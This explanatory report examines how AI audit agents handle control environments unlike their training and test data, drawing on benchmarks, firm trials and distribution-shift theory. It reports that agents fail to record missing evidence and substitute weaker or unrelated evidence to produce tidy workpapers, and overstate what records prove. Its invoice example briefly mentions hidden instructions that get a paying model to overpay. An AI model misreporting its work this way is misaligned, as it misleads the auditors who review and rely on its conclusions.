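# How AI audit agents behave when they meet controls and systems absent from their training data

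## What is an AI audit agent, and when is a control environment new to it?

An audit agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) with tools that let it open files, query databases and fill in forms. It gathers evidence, tests controls and drafts conclusions for a human auditor to review. A control is a rule, check or system setting meant to prevent or catch errors, fraud or security failures. For example, a company might require two signatures on every large payment, or set its payment software to block large payments that lack them.

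The large accounting firms began moving such agents into everyday work in 2026. In April, EY (2026) announced that it was building agents into Canvas, the platform on which its 130,000 assurance staff carry out about 160,000 audits, and that it expected them to support every audit activity by 2028. According to Christopher Alkan, writing in August, EY's first agents could help assign tasks, raise review notes, start requests to clients and answer questions about an audit with references. Agents that gather evidence and complete workpapers, the documents in which auditors record what they did and concluded, were due later in the year. KPMG has aimed more directly at testing. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reported plans for a summer pilot of "orchestration agents", which choose and launch other agents. Going Concern's *KPMG Plans to Hand Routine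 Testing Off to AI*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reported that KPMG plans to deploy agents fully on certain tests in 2027 and to have no human team on routine testing within two to three years, though people would still review it. *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026) reported that KPMG also ran a trial in which 100 agents worked alongside the human auditors of a real company.

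An agent in such wide use will meet many control environments. Here, a control environment means all the controls, systems and records of one organisation, though auditors often use the phrase more narrowly for management's attitude to control and the board's oversight of it. No two are quite alike, and some will differ from everything the agent was trained or tested on. It is hard to tell from the agent's conclusions alone whether they still hold in those environments, because they look the same either way.

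### How a control test works

If a company's revenue figure comes from a billing program, for example, anyone who can change that program can make the figure wrong, by accident or on purpose. To reduce this risk, the company uses a control that requires a second person to approve every change before it goes live. Traditionally, the developer opens a ticket, which is a numbered record in a tracking system. A tester notes on the ticket that the change works, and a manager then adds a dated approval before anyone installs the change. Guidance from IIA-Australia, a professional body for internal auditors, describes a similar process in which the system's owner authorises major changes, users or the owner test and approve them before they go live, and any exemption from the process must be documented and approved.

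An auditor testing this control first asks about its design effectiveness, meaning whether it would meet its purpose if it worked as described. If developers can approve their own tickets, it would not, however carefully they fill them in. The auditor then asks about operating effectiveness, meaning whether the control worked as described throughout the period. Both terms appear in *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the manual US government auditors use for information-system controls, has the auditor also check, between these two steps, whether the control exists and is in use. To assess operating effectiveness, it directs the auditor to consider whether the control ran at the relevant times, how consistently, and "by whom or by what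 means".

To test operation, the auditor needs a complete list of the changes that went live. From a list of 400, say, the auditor draws a sample of 25, finds the ticket for each, and compares the approval with the release. A change that went live on Tuesday with an approval dated Thursday is an exception, meaning that the control did not work as it should have. Under the PCAOB's standard, a control can still count as effective despite an exception, but the auditor has to work out what the exception implies about the risk and how much more evidence to collect.

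The PCAOB ranks the usual tests of a control by the strength of their evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control (carrying it out again oneself). Asking alone is never enough. The auditor also cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts, because a company with no control over its billing program may have avoided errors by chance.

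A test can produce two kinds of error. A false pass is a conclusion that a control works when it does not, and a false exception is a report of a control failure that did not happen.

### The same test in the hands of an agent

The agent first reads the control description ("a manager approves every change before release") and plans which records to fetch and which attributes to check in each. It then retrieves the evidence by querying the ticket system or opening files the company has supplied. From each ticket it extracts the names of the developer and approver and the dates of approval and release. It compares these with the criteria (the approver is not the developer, and approval comes before release) and drafts a conclusion that cites the evidence. Thomas Mackenzie, KPMG's US audit chief technology officer, described much the same sequence for expenses in an interview with Zaki of CFO.com.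 The agent in Clara, KPMG's audit platform, picks the expenses to test, takes in the supporting documents, extracts and compares the data, and produces the workpaper. The human auditor then reviews the outcome.

The plan matters most because it determines what will count as evidence. If the plan is wrong, the agent can carry out every later step correctly and still reach a worthless conclusion.

Sometimes people set much of the plan before the agent starts. Microsoft's *SOX Change Management Testing Agent* describes a tool that the company's internal auditors use for the test just described. (SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law behind much testing of financial controls.) The tool's first part extracts attributes such as the tester's name, the approver's name and the dates from ticket data, puts them in a standard table, and uses rules to fill in a provisional pass or fail. The second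 part boxes and labels each attribute in the source documents so that a reviewer can see where the entry came from. Microsoft says the tool saves 850 hours a year.

This design is sensible for Microsoft, which has several ticketing systems with inconsistent formats that the agent can handle. But the table's columns are set before the first record arrives, on the assumption that each change has a ticket containing a tester, an approver and some dates. Microsoft's *AI solution overviews* describes the company's internal audit tools as "tailored to our underlying systems and data". That tailoring is why they save so much time at Microsoft, but it is also a reason to question how well they would work elsewhere.

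An agent's expectations can also come from last year's files. PwC's *AI-enabled internal audit fieldwork* describes a product that suggests test steps and attributes to check, based on prior-year workpapers, walkthroughs (in which an auditor follows one transaction through the company's systems from start to finish) or assessments of a control's design. Auditors can change the suggestions before the test runs, but this safeguard depends on how well they understand what has changed since last year.

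### A company without tickets

A hypothetical company sells software by subscription and has no approval tickets for its software changes. Its developers keep the billing program in a code repository, a system that stores source code and a history of every change. The company builds the live program from one protected copy of the code, the main branch. The repository blocks any change to that branch until two people other than the change's author have reviewed it and signed their reviews electronically. Administrators can bypass the block in an emergency, such as when customers cannot log in, and the repository logs each bypass. During the year, 1,200 changes went live, six of them through the bypass.

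The company is invented, but its parts are ordinary. In *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, Sathyanarayanan (2023), writing as an IT auditor, says that tickets are usually the primary evidence of approval and describes repositories whose settings enforce review directly. He adds that an engineer who can freely edit those settings can reduce the required number of reviewers to zero and merge a change alone.

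Suppose first that all six bypasses were real emergencies, and that two colleagues reviewed each change the next morning. The control is sound, and arguably better than tickets, because software applies it to every ordinary change without relying on anyone's memory. An agent built around tickets samples 25 changes, looks for their tickets and finds none. Its rules treat a missing approver as a fail, so it drafts 25 exceptions or reports that the company has no control over software changes. The second finding would be a deficiency in design under the PCAOB's definitions, which cover a missing necessary control. All of these findings are false exceptions, because the control exists and only the tickets are missing.

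Human auditors have long had instructions to avoid this mistake. The PCAOB tells them that a smaller company may meet its control objectives differently from a large one, and that they should evaluate whether the alternative controls are effective. It also tells them to choose which controls to test based on whether those controls address the risk, regardless of how the company labels them.

Suppose instead that four of the six bypasses were not for emergencies. An administrator used them to make routine changes to the revenue calculation, and nobody reviewed the changes afterwards. The control has failed, and an agent can miss the failure in several ways.

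It may treat the repository's review records as a substitute for tickets, find two names and two dates for every change in its sample, and pass them all. The sample is unlikely to stop it. If the agent draws 25 changes at random from 1,200, the probability that it draws none of the six that went through the bypass is

(1175/1200) × (1174/1199) × … × (1170/1195) ≈ 0.88.

So about seven times in eight, the agent sees a sample with no exceptions. It extracts the data and does the arithmetic correctly, but the plan has no step for finding out who could bypass the block. To find that out, an auditor would want the bypass log and the history of the repository's settings, and the table has no column for either.

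Testing every change would remove the risk that a sample misses a problem, and Alkan quotes KPMG's global head of innovation and AI for audit on the ambition to analyze entire data populations instead of samples. This helps only if the list of changes comes from the right source. Sathyanarayanan warns that a list taken solely from the ticketing system may not be sufficient. If a company allows changes without tickets, an agent that tests every ticket will still miss the changes that have none.

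A second way to pass the control wrongly is to see that the repository's settings require two reviews on the day of the test and assume they did all year. A third is to mistake approval of an idea for approval of the code. Suppose a product manager marks some ideas on the company's list of new features as "approved", meaning worth building. The list then has an approver's name and a date for many of the changes, in the form a ticket-based agent looks for. But the manager approves each idea before anyone writes the code, so the mark can't show that a second person checked the code.

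These errors are inferred from how such agents work. Microsoft's account of its agent does not cover changes that lack tickets, and it would be unfair to assume that the tool makes these errors.

False exceptions are also easier to catch than false passes. A company that receives 25 false exceptions will object the same day and produce its review records, but hardly anyone objects to a pass. This difference supports the PCAOB's standard, which calls for more evidence to conclude that a control works than to conclude that it does not.

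### Five ways to be new

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the cases on which someone trained or tested a model and the cases it meets in use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) case is one that differs from the training or test cases in a way that may make the model's past accuracy a poor guide. The standard vocabulary distinguishes several sorts of shift, and a little notation makes the distinctions exact. Let *x* stand for everything the agent has in front of it, meaning the control description, the records and its instructions, and let *y* stand for the correct conclusion. The training or test cases then follow a probability distribution

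p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) is how often each sort of case turns up and p(y | x) is which conclusion is right for it.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. The agent meets a different mix of cases, but the right answer to any given case does not change. This shift alone can sharply lower an agent's accuracy. Suppose an agent is right on 98% of controls that leave tickets and on 60% of controls that a repository enforces, and that 95% of its test cases had tickets. Its test score is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 96%. At the company without tickets, the same agent's accuracy on software changes is 60%.

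In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same evidence now calls for a different conclusion. An unseen class is a value of *y* that never occurred in the training cases.

Researchers developed these terms largely for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. The terms only roughly fit an agent that gathers its own evidence, but they still help clarify what "unfamiliar" means in an audit. A control environment can be new in its records, its tools, its mechanisms, the local meaning of its evidence, or its control objectives.

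Unfamiliar records and formats are the mildest case. For example, the company's export may put dates in an unusual order, approvals may be in Portuguese, or reviewers may be listed by user numbers that the agent has to look up in another file. This is covariate shift, because an approval that is late in one format is late in any other. The inconsistent tickets that Microsoft built its agent to handle are another example.

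Unfamiliar tools and interfaces are riskier, because the agent's own actions determine what it sees. A repository may return only the first 100 records for a query unless the user requests the rest. An agent without experience of that interface could mistake those 100 for the full set. The result is again a kind of covariate shift, but here the agent's conclusion may be correct for the *x* it collected and still wrong for the company.

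A control can also meet a familiar objective through a mechanism the agent doesn't know. This is the main difficulty at the repository company, where the objective is still that nobody should be able to put a change live alone. GAO's manual separates objectives from mechanisms by listing control objectives and, under each, "illustrative controls", which are examples of controls that may achieve it. The type of shift depends on how the agent's criteria were written. If the criterion is the objective, the agent faces a new kind of evidence for the same question, which is covariate shift. If the criterion is "an approved ticket exists", its wording causes concept shift, because failing every change without a ticket was right at all the earlier companies but is wrong at this one.

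Familiar evidence can mean something else under local rules, as with the word "approved" on the list of feature ideas. Sathyanarayanan gives a real example. Many auditors would see a breach of the separation of duties if one person had privileged access to both the code repository and the live system, but he cautions that this is not always a red flag, because some companies have combined teams that develop and operate the software. This is a clear case of concept shift, and the agent can't detect it from the record alone. Much of what looks like concept shift in an audit is missing context, so adding the company's own rules can partly fix it. Because *x* includes whatever documents the agent has, the added rules change *x*, and the right conclusion may then follow from the evidence again.

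The last possibility is a control objective with no known counterpart. Suppose a company lets a language model read and pay incoming invoices, and must prevent suppliers from hiding instructions in an invoice's text that get the model to pay more. The usual invoice checks (whether it matches an order, adds up, and hasn't already been paid) were not designed for this. An agent whose checklist contains only those checks has no criteria for assessing the evidence. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is the unseen class, and the danger is that the agent will classify the control as the closest type it knows.

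One company can have several of these at once. The repository company has unfamiliar records and an unfamiliar mechanism, and its list of feature ideas has a meaning specific to that company.

### Absent from which data?

The phrase "absent from the training data" is ambiguous because an agent gets information at several stages, and a control may appear at some of them but not others.

In pretraining, the model's developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. That text almost certainly describes repositories that block unreviewed changes, if only because people have published articles like Sathyanarayanan's. It almost certainly doesn't include this company's settings, which are private. Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller round of training on selected examples, such as an audit firm's old workpapers. If all of those examples came from companies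 with tickets, the fine-tuning data doesn't cover the repository company, even though the pretraining data covered its type of control.

The firm's tests measure the model's accuracy in particular settings but do not teach it anything. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 audit tasks built around six invented companies, all in manufacturing or staffing services. A firm that relied on those tasks alone would have no measurement of its agent's accuracy at a bank. The tasks also come with workpaper templates that specify the procedures to perform, so they would not show whether an agent can recognize on its own that a procedure does not suit the company.

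The documents supplied at run time, meaning during the audit itself, come last: the company's change policy, the repository's settings, and the bypass log. According to Microsoft, KPMG Clara AI uses models from Azure OpenAI and Cohere and gives its agents access to enterprise data through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool finds relevant passages and gives them to the model. These passages are part of *x* and do not change the model. Supplying them is the only way an auditor can make up for a gap during the audit.

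Most audit firms cannot inspect the first of these stages, pretraining, because they use closed models. The developer of a closed model keeps the model and its training data private, and customers can only send text and receive text back. An auditor therefore cannot search the training data for a particular control. Even a search would be inconclusive, because the same control goes by many names, and a passage can explain the idea without using any of them. Asking the model does not help much, since its answer is generated text, not a record of its training data. Its performance is also ambiguous, because it may answer correctly by reasoning from similar controls, or wrongly despite having been trained on many relevant pages. An auditor can sometimes be fairly sure that a system was absent from the training data, for example when the system appeared after the latest date the data covers,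 or when nobody outside the company has ever seen a description of it. These cases are the minority, and the auditor's confidence lasts only until the supplier replaces the model.

A firm can record the other stages by keeping a list of its own fine-tuning examples and test cases, and a log of the documents that the agent received. These records allow a workable definition of "new to the agent". A control environment is new if it differs, in one or more of the five ways, from the environments in which the firm trained or tested the agent. The documents supplied at run time may or may not make up the difference.

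Approving an agent for use therefore always means approving it for some range of cases, even if nobody has written that range down. Alkan reports that EY tests and certifies its agents' capabilities before release, then monitors them for "model drift", in which a model's behaviour moves away from its original performance. This is worth doing, but a new client is a different problem. The model can behave exactly as it did when it was certified and still be wrong because the company is different.

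## How reliable are audit agents in the settings where they have been tested?

The most detailed public measurement of audit agents is FinancialAuditBench, which has 90 tasks at six invented companies. Huang and colleagues released it in September 2026 with support from Modus Audit, where most of them worked. They had access to real audit files but could not publish them, so they extracted statistics from the files, added random noise to protect the clients' privacy, and generated new companies whose figures follow similar patterns. Auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours building the tasks, reference answers and grading rules.

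Each company comes with a folder of ledgers, invoices, bank confirmations and planning documents, 179 files on average. In 45 of the tasks, the agent gets this folder and a blank workpaper, and must carry out the procedures written in the workpaper and fill it in. In the other 45, it gets a workpaper that another model has filled in, and must find and correct the errors. The agent works through a command line, has no internet access and can't ask the client for anything.

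A grading program then checks about ten points in each workpaper, such as a particular figure, a calculation or a conclusion. The workpaper passes only if every applicable point is right. A workpaper that passes can still contain errors, because the program checks only those points.

These are substantive tests, which check the amounts in the accounts directly. An agent might trace a recorded sale to a shipping document, for example, but would not test whether a manager had approved the price. The results therefore bear on control testing only indirectly, in that both kinds of work require the agent to find the right evidence and compare it with a criterion.

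### Eight attempts at the same task

Huang and colleagues ran eleven models on the 45 completion tasks, eight times each. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 69.17% of its attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 65.83%, and the other nine models ranged from 27.50% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 47.22% (Grok 4.6).

Partial credit, the share of individual points that a model got right, was much higher, at 95.84% for Opus 5.5 and above 85% for every model. The two measures are consistent. If a workpaper has ten points and a model has a 95.84% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 65% of the time (0.9584¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A reviewer can therefore expect most of what Opus 5.5 writes to be correct, but about three workpapers in ten to contain at least one error that the grader counts.

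The repeated runs are more informative. A measure called pass^k gives the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all of k separate attempts. For Opus 5.5, pass^8 was 44.44%. If every task had the same 69.17% chance of a pass on each independent attempt, the figure would have been

0.6917⁸ ≈ 0.052,

or about 5%, which is two or three tasks out of 45. In fact, Opus 5.5 passed 20 tasks all eight times. It also failed six tasks all eight times, and with equal chances even one such task would have been very unlikely. On the remaining 19 tasks, it passed a little under three-fifths of its attempts.

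The failures cluster on particular tasks. A firm that knew which tasks the agent was likely to fail could give it the first 20 and keep the last six for people, but at a new client nobody knows this in advance.

Models with similar average pass rates can also differ in how consistently they pass the same task. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 28.89% and 27.50% of single attempts. But Gemini passed 18% of the tasks every time, while Kimi passed none every time and 58% at least once. A test with only one run per task would not reveal this difference. Kimi's failures were closer to random, so running it several times and comparing the results might expose many of them. The same check would catch fewer of Gemini's failures.

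The scores also depend on the model's reasoning effort setting. In the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra ran at medium effort and passed 43.61% of attempts. It passed 23.61% at low effort and 71.11% at maximum effort, which is higher than Opus 5.5 scored at medium. At maximum effort, the average Astra attempt took 25 minutes instead of eight and cost $8.27 instead of $2.96. Huang and colleagues varied the effort only for Astra, so their results don't show which model would lead if all ran at maximum. A firm that cites a benchmark score for its agent needs to say which setting it uses in real audits.

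### Where the scores fall

The averages across all eleven models show which kinds of workpaper cause problems. The middle column gives the auditors' estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

| Workpaper | Time by hand | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 2–4 hours | 94.51% |
| Accounts payable | 4–6 hours | 68.18% |
| Cash | 3–5 hours | 56.06% |
| Fixed assets | 2–4 hours | 54.17% |
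| Debt | 3–5 hours | 52.08% |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 6–10 hours | 16.86% |
| Revenue | 8–12 hours | 7.58% |
| Accounts receivable | 6–10 hours | 4.17% |

The agents do worst on the three workpapers that take people longest. All-or-nothing grading may explain part of this, since a longer workpaper leaves more room for mistakes. It can't explain all of it, because partial-credit scores are lower too. Opus 5.5 got every checked point right on journal-entry completeness, but only 89% of them on receivables and 88% on revenue.

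The agents did worst on accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company. Their training data almost certainly covered this topic well, because every company that sells on credit has receivables and every auditing textbook discusses them.

Huang and colleagues give no overall accuracy figure for human auditors on these tasks, so a low pass rate does not show that an agent is worse than the junior staff who would otherwise do the work. Junior staff can also score low. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified accounting tasks, and they averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. Barton works for Mercor, which has a commercial interest in AI evaluation, and the comparison covers only four tasks, all well defined. It still shows how strong current models are when someone has already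 defined the task.

Older models also did better on simple work than on complicated work. *FinMaster* (2025) reported that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 90% on basic financial tasks but only 40% on complex ones that needed several steps of reasoning. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real company filings, and *FinVerBench* (2026) reports that accuracy in that test dropped by 60–90% on sets of documents that refer to one another. Newer models score much higher, so these figures are useful only as history.

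The closest public test of controls, rather than balances, is much smaller. *TrustBench* (Gurnaney, 2026) has 20 tasks covering eight controls from SOC 2, a framework that outside auditors use to report on the security of companies that handle other companies' data. Each task gives the model one to eight invented documents, such as an access policy, a log or a list of approved exceptions, with planted gaps for it to find. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI each did every task once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, at 82%, and GPT-4o had the lowest, at 44%.

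The six models' average scores ranged from 88% on change management to 43% on risk assessment, with vendor management at 46%. Individual models varied even more. GPT-4o, for example, scored 93% on change management and 19% on vendor management. A firm that had tested it only on change management could have greatly overestimated its ability to audit vendor management.

But with 20 tasks spread over eight controls, each control has only two or three, so one unusual task can change its average a lot. Gurnaney also graded the tasks by difficulty, and average scores fell from 94% at the easiest of five levels to 50% at the hardest. If most of the risk-assessment tasks were hard, their 43% average may largely reflect that difficulty rather than a weakness specific to risk assessment.

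The hardest level contains judgement tasks, on which reasonable auditors would disagree. Gurnaney reports in one place that three of these tasks average below 28% and that no model exceeds 40% on them, but later concludes that no model scores above 28% on judgement tasks. That conclusion can't be right, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% on two tasks at the same level. The safer reading is that all six models did poorly on three tasks. These models are a generation behind the best ones in FinancialAuditBench, so newer models may do better on all three.

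### What kinds of errors they make

Auditors who compared the agents' workpapers with the reference versions for Huang and colleagues found four recurring kinds of error.

Some agents changed one part of a workpaper without correcting the other parts it affected. For instance, an agent would add a figure to a table for information only, and the column total would wrongly include it.

Other agents stopped looking for evidence too early. One needed shipping details and opened a schedule prepared to provide them. When it didn't find them there, it concluded that they were unavailable, although they were in the full shipping log.

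A third error was relying on weak evidence when stronger evidence was available. To check that customers had paid, agents compared the amounts with the client's own report of cash receipts instead of a bank statement, which is much better evidence because it comes from a third party.

Huang and colleagues call the last "reluctance to leave items open". When the information that a procedure needed was missing, agents worked with whatever they had and did not record that they couldn't perform the procedure. One procedure required the auditor to look at events after the end of the financial year, which can reveal, for example, that a debt on the books was never going to be paid. The folder held no records from that period. The agent instead examined and documented transactions from the year itself.

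This last error matters most in an unfamiliar control environment, because the evidence an agent expects will often be missing. At the software company without tickets, an agent with this habit might use the "approved" marks on the list of feature ideas in place of the missing evidence and produce a tidy workpaper.

FinancialAuditBench does not measure how common the error is. Its invented files have some gaps and inconsistencies, and the grading rules skip any part of a workpaper that these affect, so that agents do not lose points for flaws in the test. As a result, a model can make things up to cover for missing evidence without losing points. The published pass rates therefore leave out much of the behaviour that a firm would most want to know about before sending an agent to a new client.

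Gurnaney's results show a different weakness, over-reporting. Claude Opus 4.7 found 94% of the planted gaps (its recall), but only 47% of the findings it reported matched a planted gap (its precision). In this report's terms, Opus 4.7 made few false passes on the planted gaps but possibly many false exceptions. GPT-4o made many false passes, since it found only 55% of the planted gaps.

"Possibly" is needed because of how TrustBench keeps score. A program looks for keywords in the model's answer, and on the harder tasks it combines precision P and recall R into one number:

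F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

TrustBench lowers a model's score for reporting real problems that Gurnaney didn't plant. If a task has two planted gaps and a model reports both, plus two other real problems, its recall is 100%, its precision is 50%, and its score is 67%. A model that reported only the planted gaps would score 100%. Gurnaney acknowledges this and gives an example of a valid extra finding, an emergency approval sent by private message that left no audit trail. Opus 4.7's true precision is therefore probably higher than the measured 47%, but how much higher is unknown. TrustBench is also the work of one person, so no second auditor helped decide which findings counted.

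*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) includes 12 standard tasks in which models review the records of automated stock-trading systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.3% and GPT-5.5 averaged 85.0%. The models could often identify mechanical evidence, such as a change to a risk limit, but were less reliable when a task's wording encouraged them to overstate what the records proved.

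In the 45 review tasks, Huang and colleagues had a second agent check the first one's work, testing ten models with one run each. Of the workpapers that the reviewing agents received, 28.89% already passed. That share rose to 62.22% after review by Opus 5.5, but only to 33.33% after review by GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. Every model improved the average, but some workpapers were worse after review.

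Even with the best reviewer, 17 of the 45 workpapers still failed. Opus 5.5 did slightly better when it started from a blank template, but the review tasks were run only once, so the difference could be chance. The agents' work is also hard for human reviewers to check because the agents tended to describe at length how they had reached an answer without making clear what the evidence showed.

### The same legal right on 456 websites

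The tests described so far all use documents prepared for the purpose. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested an agent on real websites. California law gives people a right to see the personal data a company holds about them, and companies that trade in such data have to provide a way to ask for it. Many make this harder than it needs to be with design tricks called dark patterns, such as hiding the link or demanding a passport.

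The agent, which used GPT-5, opened each site in a browser and followed the request process up to the point of submission. It then decided whether each of eight dark patterns was present and cited its evidence. Unlike the other tests, this one covers sites that must all serve the same legal right but do so through processes each company built itself. The task is very different from a financial audit, but an audit agent faces a similar problem when it meets a familiar control objective and an unfamiliar mechanism.

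To check the agent, the researchers first labeled 100 randomly chosen sites by hand. When given only definitions of the eight dark patterns, the agent agreed with the human labels in 70.8% of cases. Telling it that it was an auditor lowered agreement to 63.6%, because it raised many more false alarms, though it also caught more of the dark patterns. Worked examples of each pattern raised agreement to 83.5%. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples raised it to 86.7%, but this last gain was small enough to be due to chance.

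The examples made by far the largest difference, which is encouraging for preparing agents for new kinds of environment. However, Sun and colleagues took most of the examples from the same 100 sites they tested the agent on. They removed details that would identify a company, but the examples still described the kinds of trick those sites used. The agent may therefore score below 86.7% on sites that were not used to write its instructions.

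Accuracy also varied widely between patterns. The agent was right 96.6% of the time about unnecessary extra steps, which are usually visible on a single page. Its weakest result was on hidden information, where it found only 40.5% of the cases that human reviewers had found. To notice that information is missing from a page or is inside an unopened menu, the agent has to explore beyond what is currently visible. The repository company's bypass log is similarly difficult because an agent has to think to ask for it.

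When the agent correctly reported a dark pattern, its explanation was sound 98.5% of the time. A reviewer who reads only the reported findings will see good reasoning but learn nothing about the cases the agent missed.

The agent was also unreliable at detecting whether it had finished. On the 100 sites, the software that ran it recorded 95% of the processes as completed, but the researchers' check found that only 87% were. Sometimes the agent had filled in the first page of a form and stopped without pressing "next". All the accuracy figures above exclude the unfinished sites. Counting those sites as failures would put the agent's accuracy at about 75% (0.87 × 0.867).

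The researchers then ran the same agent on the other 356 sites. The recorded completion rate was 89% and the verified rate was 79%, down from 87% on the first 100 sites. The agent might have done worse on the new sites because the researchers had refined its instructions on the first 100, though chance could account for much of the drop. More than half of all the failures came from crashes, timeouts and security checks such as CAPTCHAs, which have little to do with reasoning. Nobody labelled the 356 sites by hand, so the agent's accuracy on them is unknown, although they would have been a better test of how it handles designs its developers had not studied.

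### A trial on a real company

KPMG's trial of more than 100 agents alongside its own auditors came closer to real audit work than any of these tests. The trial audited a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London. According to Umesh (2026), in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*, the agents worked in every phase of the audit, gathering and analysing data, documenting their work, proposing next steps and drafting findings. KPMG did not use the results to sign off the accounts, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*.

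In *KPMG AI audit pilot nearly matches human accountants* (Ingham, 2026), Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, says that "in most cases" the agents' audit was aligning with the normal one. She also says the agents went deeper than the staff in some areas and asked better questions. But Kobie describes the results as mixed. At least one agent could not match regulations with the company's documents, a failure relevant to unfamiliar controls, and an auditor had to step in.

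The press accounts give no further detail about the failure, such as which regulations or documents were involved, or whether the agent reported that it was stuck or an auditor happened to notice. Whether the agent reported the problem matters a great deal, because an agent that carries on with the wrong match instead of stopping to ask for help may produce a false pass.

The accounts also give no error rate. "In most cases" could mean 55% or 99%, and it is unclear what counts as a case. Agreement with the normal audit doesn't establish accuracy, because both teams could have missed the same problem. To assess the disagreements, a reader would need to know how often the agents were right, how often the staff were right, and how many of the agents' better questions led to a finding. KPMG presumably has much of this information, since the system logs every interaction with a timestamp, according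 to Daily Pioneer.

The reported details of the set-up suggest that conditions were favourable. Staff set the agents' objectives, gave them information about the company and its previous audits, and checked their work throughout, so the company was not entirely new to the agents. Burnet also cautioned that few companies have data clean enough for using AI on this scale. KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, and results for each company, if published, would be much more useful than a single success. PwC has run similar parallel audits, according to Daily Pioneer.

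### Difficult or unfamiliar?

In these tests, agents fairly consistently do well when someone has named the procedure and the evidence is in one obvious place. They do worse when they have to look in several places and decide which source to trust, and worse still when the important fact is that something is missing. Unfamiliar control environments often present these difficulties, so it is reasonable to expect more errors there, but this is an inference that none of these tests checked directly.

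The tasks differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, and either difference could explain why models in TrustBench scored 88% on change management but 43% on risk assessment. The models may have seen many worked examples of change management and few of risk assessment. Or risk assessment may take more judgement, and the models would do just as badly after seeing many examples.

Unfamiliarity and difficulty call for different remedies. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the firm can give the agent examples and documents from the new environment, and the agent may then be as reliable there as anywhere else. If difficulty is the cause, more examples may not help much, and the firm should keep people on that kind of work even at its oldest clients.

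The agents failed almost every time on receivables, one of the most ordinary parts of an audit, which shows that difficulty alone can cause failure. An agent's failure at a new client therefore does not necessarily result from the client's unusual systems. Performance at an unfamiliar company also need not be lower than 69%, because the company's controls can be strange but very simple, and an agent may do better on them than on a familiar company's revenue.

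Comparing the six companies in FinancialAuditBench can't separate the two causes either, because the companies don't represent six different ways of running a business. One program generated them all, with the same types of workpaper and mostly the same kinds of document. They differ in their figures and, to some extent, in their industry.

One small experiment by Huang and colleagues comes close to changing only one thing. They gave GPT-6 Astra the same eight workpapers from one company, with the same tasks and evidence, first through the usual command line and then through a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The model passed 54.69% of attempts through the command line and 50.00% on the desktop, where the work took 283 minutes instead of 65. It made only one desktop attempt at each workpaper and passed four, so a fifth pass would have reversed the comparison. The experiment also changed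 only the interface, and there is no reason to think that a desktop was new to the model.

The same design could work for controls if someone wrote pairs of tasks that were equally hard for a human auditor and differed only in whether the agent had met that kind of control before.

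## Does what an agent learned in one environment carry over to another?

An audit firm can measure how often its agent is right at companies where people already know the answers, and it wants to use that figure to predict how the agent will do at the next company. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) worked out the limits of such predictions in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used for a new user, but their result covers any program that sorts cases into two classes, such as pass and fail.

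### What past accuracy guarantees

Call the old companies the source, S, and the new company the target, T. Let h be the rule by which the agent turns evidence into a pass or a fail, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of cases it gets wrong in each place. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term on the right is the agent's error rate at the old companies, which the firm has already measured. The second term, ½d, measures how much the evidence differs between the two places. Any two rules that an agent of this kind could use will disagree with each other on some share of source cases and some share of target cases. The term is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair of rules. The firm can estimate it using records from both places, without knowing the correct answers.

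The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error for any single rule the agent could use. If no single rule works well in both environments, λ is large.

Suppose the agent sees only whether each software change has an approved ticket. At the old companies, 95% of changes have a ticket and should pass, and the other 5% have none and should fail. The rule "pass with a ticket, fail without" makes no errors there. At the software company without tickets, suppose two colleagues reviewed every change, so every change should pass. The share of changes without a ticket goes from 5% to 100%, so ½d is 0.95. The best shared rule passes everything, which is wrong for 5% of the old changes and none of the new ones, so λ is 0.05. The bound is 0 + 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, which means the agent could be wrong about every change. In this example it is, because it fails every change without a ticket.

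The missing tickets at least give the firm an obvious warning, but the "approved" marks on the company's list of feature ideas give none. Suppose that every change, at the old companies and the new one, has a name, a date and the word "approved" beside it. The source error is zero, and so is d, because the records look the same. But at the old companies the mark meant that someone had checked the code, and at the new one it means that a manager liked the idea. A rule that accepts the mark as proof of review is always wrong at the new company, and a rule that rejects it is always wrong at the old ones. So λ is 1, and the bound is again 1, even though both quantities the firm can measure are zero.

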